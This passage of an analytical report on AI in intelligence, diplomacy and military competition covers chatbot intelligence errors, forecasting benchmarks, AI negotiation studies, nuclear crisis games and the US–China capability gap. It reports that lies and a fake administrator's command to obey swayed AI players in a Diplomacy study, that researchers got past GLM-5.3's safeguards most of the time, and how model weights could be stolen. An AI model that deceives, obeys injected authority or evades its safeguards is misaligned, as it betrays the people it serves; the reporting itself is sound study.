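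CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Pentagon did not comment. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks, if any, the report went through before it reached the operation's planners.

The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers may well doubt a chatbot's answer on a screen, but they are used to trusting formal intelligence reports, and the format hid the fact that the central claim came from a chatbot. Very few ships carry nuclear components, so the claim also warranted doubt until someone had confirmed it by other means.

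People can make this kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of taking chemical-weapons ingredients to Iran, and an inspection found none on board. AI adds speed and volume. More than 1.3 million Defense Department personnel used the Pentagon's AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months, according to TechRadar. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that similar errors have turned up elsewhere in the intelligence community, and that some officials feel AI is pushing analysts to publish faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* adds that no single standard exists for verifying the tools' output, and that several of CNN's sources think younger analysts trust the tools too readily.

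Putting a human in charge of the final decision may not be enough. In January, researchers at Wharton found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and follow the AI's judgment even when they know it is wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". Researchers at Princeton found that a popular chatbot made its users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Defense One, which describes both studies, found little evidence that the Pentagon was monitoring its staff for such effects.

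### What open data gives away

Pruet and colleagues divide secrets into two kinds. Social secrets are facts about people, such as what ministers said to each other about a war plan. They stay secret as long as security holds and human behaviour is hard to predict. Technological secrets are facts about the physical world, such as an algorithm or a trick of physics used in a weapon, so a rival can rediscover them even if security holds. The British agency GCHQ, for example, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it private for years before anyone described it in the open literature.

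Military movements are a modest kind of social secret, because they follow from orders and habits. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, warns that enemies could find US forces through "patterns in the way we do operations".

Chinese companies tried to sell this kind of intelligence during the war with Iran, according to *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence 'exposing' U.S. forces* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, April). MizarVision, founded in Hangzhou in 2021, runs AI on Chinese and Western data, which appears to include satellite images and the position signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. Before the war began, images credited to the company showed two US aircraft carrier groups heading to the Middle East and gave the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Another Hangzhou company, Jing'an Technology,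 claimed that in a few days around the start of February it had locked onto more than 100 US warships and dozens of aircraft, and recorded more than 100,000 movements.

Some of these claims are more credible than others. AI can readily count aircraft on a runway from a clear photograph. Jing'an also published, then deleted, what it said was a recording of two B-2 stealth bombers talking to each other, but US officials doubt that Chinese companies can penetrate such communications. A person familiar with MizarVision told the newspaper that the company has no real-time access to American satellite images. Older images can still reveal a base, but they can't give a missile crew the current position of a moving carrier.

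MizarVision also says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Yet analysts say the raid caught Beijing off guard. Both could be true, because seeing forces gather is much easier than knowing whether a president will use them. Similarly, commercial satellites showed Russian troops at Ukraine's border for weeks before the 2022 invasion, but several European governments still doubted that they would attack.

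### Inferring a decision made behind closed doors

In the extreme case, Pruet and colleagues suggest, AI might do a good job of approximating what officials said in a meeting that nobody spied on or leaked. To do this it would have to work backwards from what the government did afterwards. Each outward sign changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if they decided to act / chance of the sign if they did not)

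Suppose an agency thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has decided to invade its neighbour. It then sees the rival cancel leave, move blood supplies forward and call up truck drivers, each of which is four times as likely if the rival has decided to invade. If the signs are independent, the chance of an invasion rises to 77 percent. But an army would also do all three for a large exercise. If they all follow from a single order to mobilise, they count as one sign, and the chance rises to only 17 percent.

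AI could notice many more signs of a rival's plans than a human team could, including faint ones such as changes in fuel purchases or in the wording of official speeches. But it would need past cases to learn how well each sign predicts what a rival will do. It should therefore work best on routine decisions by large bureaucracies, such as when a navy rotates its ships, because these provide many cases. It should work worst on rare choices by one person, such as whether to start a war, since few leaders have decided to start more than one.

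It also fails if the leader has not yet decided. A leader may prepare for war to keep the option open, then decide the night before.

### Forecasting what others will do

An agency can forecast what officials are likely to do without knowing what they said. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, set the human standard. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* found that they could predict events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away.

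In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's test. Some of the questions come from databases, such as records of armed conflict or share prices, and forecasters can do well on them by applying statistics patiently. Others come from prediction markets and often concern one-off events. A system from the company Cassi AI was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions.

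A weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, and the AI systems are answering different questions. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* argues that the result is an extrapolation rather than a direct contest. Before the July results, the superforecasters had led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess.

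The forecasting site Metaculus pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores, where a negative number means the humans did better.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
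| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Chance could easily produce a gap as large as the summer one between equally good teams. The best individual humans are still ahead, with four professionals beating every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars developing the winning bot, which beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. If one person can do that, a state will struggle to keep a lead in forecasting methods. A lasting edge would have to come from data its rivals don't have, such as intercepted messages.

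The low price of AI forecasts may matter more than their accuracy. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week, while one from the startup FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, a foreign ministry could buy 2,000 AI forecasts at $5 each and monitor many small disputes that it would never have paid experts to study. The forecasting company Mantic has already worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. In the same article, the co-founder of a competitor worries that Russia or China may have better systems.

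None of these tests quite matches what a government needs to know about a rival. Questions in the Metaculus Cup extend only four months ahead, and a forecaster at Mantic thinks that humans are still better at forecasting over periods of years. On a market question, a bot can start from the market price, but there is no such price for a plan known only to the people making it. As with the two mountain passes, even a perfect forecaster can give only the odds if a rival chooses at random.

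Governments also want to know how a rival would respond to something they might do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on these conditional questions about a year ago, it did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts think it has improved since but still trails the best superforecasters. These questions are harder partly because past patterns may not show what caused what. Suppose clashes at sea are more common in the months after the United States sends an aircraft carrier. The carrier may have provoked them, or the United States may send carriers only when a clash is already likely. A forecaster who can't tell which is true could predict the clashes correctly and still give bad advice about whether to send the carrier.

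Better knowledge of a rival does not always make war less likely. Pruet and colleagues note that a government that knows little about its rival may attack out of fear, but one that knows a great deal may attack because it is confident of winning.

### Silence, false data and deception

A state that knows rivals are using AI to watch its forces will hide more of what they do. Its ships can switch off their position signals, its commanders can send orders by courier, and its leaders can tell fewer people about their plans. These measures slow its own forces down. A fleet that normally transmits can also alert rivals by suddenly going silent, so a careful navy would go silent at random times in peacetime too. When reporters asked Hegseth, the US defence secretary, about adversaries passing intelligence to Iran, he said that "we move things around".

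Sending false data can mislead an agency more than going silent. A ship, for example, can broadcast a position hundreds of miles from where it is. An agency that compares the signal with a satellite image will see that the position is false, so merging many sources makes deception harder, because the deceiver has to fake all of them consistently. But AI also makes fakes easier to produce. Bradley said in August that his staff had made deepfakes, apparently as a joke, that most people outside his inner circle probably could not have detected. A US counter-intelligence official told Defense One that AI had made deception "scalable" and that every source of information would become more suspect.

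The shipping example shows how cheap deception could make alarms less reliable. Suppose a rival makes 500 innocent ships look guilty, with forged manifests and suspicious detours, and the detector flags 99 percent of them. The agency now has about 600 alarms, of which 10 are real. The detector is as good as before, but the share of alarms that are real has fallen from 9 percent to less than 2 percent.

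A rival could also practise deceiving the model an agency uses. With a copy of that model, or a commercial one that behaves similarly, the rival can enter false signs until it learns which ones change the forecast. This would favour agencies that keep their best models private or still have human sources to check the forecasts against.

Bradley also expects AI agents to break into databases and alter the intelligence inside, and says the US government is working hard to protect those databases. An altered record is worse than a forged signal because analysts would use it to judge everything else.

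Bradley regards early, credible exposure of hostile behaviour as a critical advantage, because it helps allies to act together. Fakes can weaken this advantage, because allies who know that anyone can fabricate a recording or a satellite image may doubt a real one. The state that collected it may then have to reveal how it did so before they believe it. A former State Department intelligence official told Defense One that the United States had given up important tools for detecting foreign influence campaigns, and that analysts elsewhere in government now see little benefit to their careers in reporting them. Better AI would not fix this reluctance, because someone still has to be willing to pass on what it finds.

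## Diplomacy: negotiation, coercion and influence over allies

A government that knows what its rival wants still has to turn that knowledge into an agreement or a concession. AI research capability could help by making its negotiators and planners more skilful, strengthening its threats, or giving it things other countries want, such as the best AI models and the chips to run them. Researchers have tested negotiating skill in many experiments, but the evidence on threats and inducements comes mostly from theory and history.

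### Playing Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then write down their moves and reveal them all at once. It is hard to win without allies, but promises are not binding. In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, the first AI system to play the game as well as people. Cicero combined a language model, which wrote its messages, with a planning program that inferred the other players' intentions from their conversations. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league, scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game.

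Cicero seems to have won mainly by choosing better moves. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most games, but concluded that humans were still better at communication and persuasion.

General-purpose models can now play the game Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had each model play France 20 times against six copies of a small model. When players could not send messages, OpenAI's o3 beat the Chinese model Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, on a score that combines years survived with territory held. When messages were allowed, the lead shrank to 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The other players were much friendlier toward o3 than toward Kimi-K2, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this made o3 less likely to take its allies' territory.

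The researchers also set up a position in which all six other powers considered Turkey an enemy, and told the AI playing Turkey to win them over using one assigned method in each trial. Lies and sincere apologies worked much more often than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command to obey worked about as often as the best of these methods and improved relations by more than twice as much. All the targets were the same small model, so the experiment is poor evidence about persuading a foreign minister, but better evidence of the risk to a ministry that lets an AI agent answer its messages.

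### Bargaining over prices

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, tested AI in ordinary commercial bargaining. They asked 253 people to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran about 120,000 negotiations over a used chair, a tenancy and a job offer. Agents with friendly, sympathetic instructions reached agreement more often but got less from the deals they made, while dominant agents got more. Human negotiators face the same trade-off, and a government would have to choose which kind of agent to use. A friendly agent makes sense when a breakdown in talks would do serious harm, and a dominant one when the other side badly needs a deal.

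All the agents in that competition used the same model, so its results do not measure the advantage of a better one. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured that advantage in a market where AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees, who could not intervene once trading began. In some runs, each employee had an even chance of getting the company's strongest model at the time or its smallest. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

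The employees did not notice the gap. On a seven-point fairness scale, they rated the stronger model's deals 4.05 on average and the weaker model's 4.06. A government with inferior AI might similarly sign a slightly worse trade agreement without realising it. But treaty negotiators usually have months to check a text and can consult experts, while the employees' agents closed their deals alone.

Better intelligence about the other side does not always lead to better deals. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told AI agents what their negotiating partners valued. The agents understood this information early and accurately, but did not reliably get more for themselves. Opening offers influenced the final agreement more than each side's preferences did. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language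 models bargained cautiously and accepted most offers, whereas people made strategic concessions.

Most of these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, so they probably understate what AI can now do. In February, Pruet and colleagues still considered it an open question what would let AI devise better negotiating tactics than humans.

### Nuclear crises between language models

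Two studies from 2026 tested how AI behaves when the stakes are much higher. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides announced an intended action and secretly chose their actual one from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally, an accident replaced a player's choice with a more violent one.

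At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear threats and attacks. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice by accident.

GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline that it played against other models, despite having greater nuclear capability than its opponents. It was so consistently restrained that its opponents began to treat escalation as safe. In games with a deadline, it was much more aggressive and won six of eight. Payne concludes that superior weapons bring no leverage if the other side thinks their owner will not use them. This fits theories of coercion developed long before AI, but four games is a very small sample, and the games with deadlines used different scenarios, which may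 explain part of the change.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found far more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, with different countries in the leading role, and collected about 380,000 multiple-choice answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, but chose to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent.

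The two results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single decisions. Payne's average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 decisions in total. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once. The rest of the difference may be because the models in Payne's games were trying to win and often faced an opponent who had already escalated.

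Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, and models gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the crisis questions. The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States, though some of this may reflect real differences in strategy. A minister who used such a model would need to ask it the same question many times and consider how much the answers varied.

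The arms-control questions did not offer conditional cooperation as an answer, even though most real arms-control proposals take that form. Two of the models refused to cooperate about 70 percent of the time. When Jensen and colleagues repeated a few of these questions with the extra option "None of the above", the eight models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

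### How far games carry over

Pozniak and Sania (2026) point out in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* that real-world negotiators can combine issues in countless ways, and can even dissolve the institutions that enforce the rules. Governments hide what they want, pursue several aims at once, such as security, trade and re-election, and may need a parliament's approval for whatever they sign. Nobody can observe what would have happened if a government had made a different offer. Whether a treaty succeeded is therefore partly a political judgement.

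The results of diplomacy are hard to check, which matters for forecasts because AI has improved fastest at work whose results are easy to check. A treaty may take ten years to succeed or fail, and nobody can run it again with different terms. Pozniak and Sania screened almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 relevant papers. *TradeWar* (2026), which presents a simulated trade negotiation, says the simulation is not meant for recommending real policies, and *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) makes no claim that language models behave as states do.

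Pozniak and Sania recommend dividing foreign-policy work into small tasks that people can test separately and then recombine. AI could plausibly become excellent at many of these, such as searching a draft treaty for loopholes or working out which package of tariffs would suit both sides. That would help small countries most, because they often send a handful of officials to negotiate with delegations of hundreds. A large state would gain a lasting advantage only if it had much better models than everyone else.

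Even a perfect negotiator cannot talk a government into giving up something it values more than what it gets in return. Weisiger similarly argues that no propaganda, however well worded, will persuade officials, soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests, and that people may resist a message more strongly if they suspect an AI wrote it. A state that wants more than skill alone can win has to change what the other side would lose by refusing.

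### The bargaining model of war

Political scientists analyse threats with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in its best-known form in 1995. In the model, war harms both sides, so there should always be some agreement that both prefer to fighting. The model's purpose is to explain why they sometimes fail to reach one.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. If each has an even chance of winning, each can expect 50 − 10 = 40 from fighting. The first state will therefore accept any share of 40 or more. The second also insists on at least 40 for itself, so it will concede up to 60. Any split that gives the first state between 40 and 60 is better for both than war. In general, the first state will settle for x if

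pV − a ≤ x ≤ pV + b

where p is its chance of winning, V is the value of the prize, and a and b are the costs of war to the first and second state. The right-hand side is the most that the second state will concede.

Now suppose that AI research gives the first state a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. It can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it demands at least 70. The second state doesn't know about the weapon and will still concede no more than 60. The talks fail, although a deal would have left both states better off.

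| Situation | Least the first state accepts | Most the second state concedes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both know the odds are even | 40 | 60 | Deal between 40 and 60 |
| The first state secretly has an 80 percent chance | 70 | 60 | No deal |
| Both know it has an 80 percent chance | 70 | 90 | Deal between 70 and 90 |
| The second state learns of the weapon and cuts the chance to 60 percent | 50 | 70 | Deal between 50 and 70 |

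A state cannot coerce a rival with a capability the rival knows nothing about. If it announces that it has a new weapon, the rival may assume the announcement is a bluff, because a state without the weapon would have the same reason to make it.

A country famous for its AI research might win concessions with weapons it does not have, but its rival would have to be fairly sure they were real. Suppose the second state has to make a single final offer. If it offers 70, the first state accepts whether or not it has the weapon, and the second state keeps 30. If it offers 40, a first state without the weapon accepts, leaving the second state 60, but one with the weapon goes to war, leaving the second state 20 − 10 = 10. The larger offer is therefore better for the second state only if it thinks the chance that the weapon exists is above 60 percent.

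### Revealing a capability

A state usually has to reveal something that helps its rival defeat a weapon in order to prove that it has the weapon. In 1927 the British government read out decoded Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then changed its codes, and British code-breakers lost access to its most important diplomatic messages. A software flaw discovered by AI would be just as fragile, because a rival who saw it in use could repair it within days.

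In the earlier example, the first state does better by revealing its weapon than by going to war only if the chance that the weapon still works after the rival learns of it is greater than two-thirds. If it still works, the two sides might settle in the middle of the new range, at 80. If the rival finds a complete defence, they return to the old range and might settle at 50. If the first state keeps the secret and goes to war, it can expect 70. When the chance is below two-thirds, a secret weapon is worth more in a surprise attack than in negotiation, which makes it dangerous to both sides.

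Capabilities differ greatly in how well they hold up once a rival learns about them. A rival cannot quickly offset a large fleet of interceptors or a much more productive arms industry. Code-breaking and hacking tools are easy to defeat once discovered, but AI research has so far produced the most in these fields. The first military benefits of an AI lead are therefore better suited to spying and surprise than to open coercion.

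A state can sometimes reveal a result while hiding its source. In 1917 Britain decoded a telegram in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Before showing it to the Americans, British intelligence obtained another copy in Mexico, so that Germany would blame a leak there. A modern government can plausibly credit satellites, agents or commercial data instead of the real source. Pruet and colleagues say it is difficult to know when revealing a secret capability is stabilising.

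The model also explains why conventional superiority counts for less against a nuclear power. If each side's losses from war were 1,000 instead of 10, both states would rather give up the whole territory than fight, even the first, with its 80 percent chance of winning. Raising the odds of victory barely changes what either can demand. The result then depends on which side seems more willing to risk war, as it did in Payne's games, and better research does not make a government more willing to do so.

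### Chips, models and computing

The United States can also offer or refuse other countries access to its AI technology. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips freely, limited sales to most other countries, and barred sales to China, Russia and some others. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May and chose to bargain with countries one at a time. That month it announced plans with the United Arab Emirates for an enormous AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and in November it approved sales of Nvidia's advanced chips to state-backed companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

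This kind of leverage had already produced a concession. The Emirati company G42 reduced its ties to Chinese technology suppliers under American pressure, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But changing suppliers is a modest concession, and an ally would want much more than chips before it joined a war or broke off trade with China.

Using chips as leverage against China has been harder, because China has leverage of its own and would rather build up domestic chipmakers than depend on a supplier that might cut it off. In April 2025 the United States stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip made to comply with earlier export rules. It reversed the decision in July, and US officials linked the reversal to talks over rare earths. China dominates the supply of these minerals, which are used in powerful magnets. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying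 the H20. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds.

A threat to cut off access to American AI is weaker when the target has a good alternative. If open Chinese models stay only a few months behind the best American ones, a country that lost access to American models could switch to the Chinese ones. It could download them for free, but it would still need computers to run them, and chips and computing power are much harder to replace. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that in May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI clusters, and China had 15 percent.

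Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring this dependence with National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. They also propose tracking how long a government would need to redirect its computers in an emergency. By these measures, a country that rents its computing abroad could look well supplied in peacetime but have little of its own in a crisis.

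If the most important AI capabilities need far more computing than anyone has yet built, perhaps only the United States and China will be able to develop them, and access to them will become extremely valuable. If they turn out to be cheap to develop, most of the leverage from controlling access will disappear. Segal describes middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union pursuing "AI sovereignty", meaning control over their own AI technology, to reduce their dependence. He doubts they can achieve it if costs keep rising or advanced models begin to speed up their own development.

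Threats to withdraw access encourage this search for alternatives. In its August report, CNAS advised the United States to offer AGI that is compatible with democracy and to avoid unnecessary constraints on other countries' choices. CNAS also wants to keep American technology from helping China's AI development. These aims can conflict, because a buyer in a third country may object to American rules about whom it can work with.

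Private companies hold much of this leverage. Segal warns that they could cut weaker states off from models or computing in a dispute over taxes or content rules. Anthropic, for example, chose which organisations got early access to Mythos. A foreign government whose banks were not chosen would have had to negotiate with Anthropic to get them access.

### When superiority does not bring results

Weisiger cites Afghanistan and Iraq as cases where military power failed to bring the desired political result. Both wars began with quick victories. US-led forces helped drive the Taliban from Kabul in 2001, and took Baghdad in about three weeks in 2003. But Iraq fell into years of insurgency, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021. Faster victories would not have given either country a government that its people accepted. Weisiger thinks AGI might even make occupation harder, because people would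 become more nationalistic if they suspected that messages favouring the occupier were AI propaganda.

He extends the argument to the most extreme advantage, a reliable nuclear monopoly. Nuclear powers have often struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons, as the United States did in Vietnam, so he doubts that a monopoly would settle everyday disputes.

The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. In September 1945 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would make the Soviet Union more accommodating. The conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. During the blockade the United States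 sent Britain B-29 bombers, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan. The Soviet Union maintained the blockade for most of a year, until an airlift had shown that the city could survive without road and rail links.

Those who expect more from an AI lead can reply that this monopoly was weaker than it sounds. The United States had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948, and could not be confident that these would stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. Its public was tired of war, and its leaders never seriously threatened to destroy Soviet cities unless Moscow gave up Eastern Europe. Fear of war with the only nuclear power may also have been part of the reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the planes supplying Berlin, though such an effect is hard to see.

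An atomic bomb was also too destructive for most disputes, so threats to use it were hard to believe. A broad lead in AI research could give a government many smaller options, such as disabling an air-defence network without killing anyone. A rival might find threats to use these much more credible. The government could also combine such threats with offers of technology that the United States had no equivalent for in 1948.

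Limited demands also succeed more often than attempts to remake a country. In 1991 the US-led coalition wanted Iraq to leave Kuwait, and it achieved that with superior weapons. The reply is therefore persuasive for a specific demand on a state without nuclear weapons, such as withdrawing from a border area or giving up a weapons programme. It is much less persuasive for demands that threaten a government's survival, because leaders have little reason to give in if they expect to lose power by doing so.

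## Secrecy and how long a lead lasts

Whether a state uses better AI to fight, spy or bargain, its advantage lasts only until its rivals can do the same. A lead is the time by which one developer or state is ahead of the next in AI capability. It has military value only if the leader can turn it into something usable before the rival does. The period in which the leader alone has a new tool or weapon in service is

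time alone = L + R − A

where L is the lead, A is the time the leader needs to get from an AI capability to something its forces use, and R is the time the rival needs for the same steps.

Suppose the lead is seven months. Either side can use an AI-written hacking tool within a day of developing it, so the leader has the tool to itself for about seven months. A major American weapon takes about 12 years to deliver. If the rival takes just as long, the leader still has the weapon to itself for seven months, but only after those 12 years. If the rival needs only 11 years, it has the weapon five months before the leader does. For slow projects, an ordinary difference in procurement time outweighs the whole lead, which supports The Cipher Brief's view that a gap of a few months means little militarily.

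Surprise is harder to achieve because the discovery has to stay secret until it is deployed. A rival who learns of it halfway through can copy it or start on a countermeasure. A seven-month lead is much longer than the six weeks Honeywell needed to get a drone flying by itself, but it is too short for the US military's process for certifying AI vendors and models, which can take over a year according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief.

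### How far ahead the United States is

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The opinion article in The Cipher Brief, from the same month, puts the gap at two to three months but cites no measurement.

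Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make them work. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far such models are behind by finding the first closed model with an equal score and counting the days between the two releases. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, most were two to six months behind when they came out. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind. The gap then grows until a better open model comes out. By 3 December no open model had beaten Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it was 93 days behind.

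The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not.

The gap in a particular skill may matter more to an armed force than the average gap. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. That month an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world for general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Yet it did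 badly in the hacking tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Given 41 flaws in a browser component, the best US models ran their own code on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 never did. By September, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 down to ninth in the general ranking.

A Chinese company soon closed much of the gap in hacking. Five months after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, had similarly strong abilities. In simulated tests, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). Anthropic competes with Zhipu, but an outside estimate is similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with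 the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

These figures compare models that outsiders can test. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief that China also operates models it has not made public. American companies have unreleased models too, including the ones that found December's cryptographic weaknesses. About four to eight months is a fair estimate of the gap between public models, but the gap between the best private ones could be smaller or larger, and nobody outside the two governments and their companies can say by how much.

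### How rivals catch up

Following usually takes less effort than leading. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that if each improvement takes more computing power and data than the last, the leader must work harder for each advance than the follower does to catch up. The follower can also learn from what the leader has done.

Rivals can sometimes catch up once they know that something works, even if the leader keeps the method secret. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how to build one. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek matched it with an open model 130 days later. DeepSeek also published its method. Developers may publish less in future. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, told Pruet and colleagues that if AI can quickly reverse-engineer inventions, trade secrets may become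 more valuable than patents, which require disclosure.

Employees can take unpublished ideas with them when they change jobs. Of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips for experiments. That retention rate is good evidence against a general brain drain, but one person may be enough to pass on a key idea, and a few prominent researchers have returned to China to run AI work.

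A rival could also steal the model itself by copying its weights, which are just a large file. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and thezvi's *On Kimi K3* places that size near the bottom of the plausible range for Mythos. At one byte each, they would fit on a portable hard drive, and a hacker with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about six hours. If the company limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the copy would take more than eight months, and the model would be out of date by then, but an employee could get around the limit by copying the weights onto a hard drive.

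Security specialists rate AI companies on a scale of one to five, where five means that a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a very capable state. Relying on assessments from 2024 and 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rated the companies at two or three and doubted that quick fixes could raise them to four or five within months. The companies have since tightened their security. AI may help both the people protecting their secrets and the people trying to steal them.

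Stealing a model would erase a lead in capability at once, but some other advantages would remain. By Segal's figures for 2025, the United States had five times as much AI computing as China, so it could run about five copies of the model for every one China could run. A thief without the skill to build the next version would also have to steal again.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer learn from a model without stealing it. The developer sends a strong model many questions, then trains its own model to reproduce the answers and the reasoning. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites a 2023 Stanford experiment in which researchers spent $600 teaching a model to follow instructions. They started from a Meta model that had cost $82,000 to train, so distillation replaced only the last part of the training.

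On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason why the American lead has shrunk. On one leaderboard, the gap between the best US and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026.

thezvi thinks distillation clearly helped Kimi K3 but does not come close to fully explaining its performance, because Moonshot had also built a much larger model than before. Kimi K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. Distillation probably helps a follower keep up more than it helps it overtake, since someone else has to build the model being distilled first.

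Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could widen to nine months as Chinese labs face export controls and a crackdown on distillation. If it does, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

A developer can prevent distillation completely by letting no outsider use its model, but a rival may still independently make the same discoveries that the developer made with it.

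### Independent discovery

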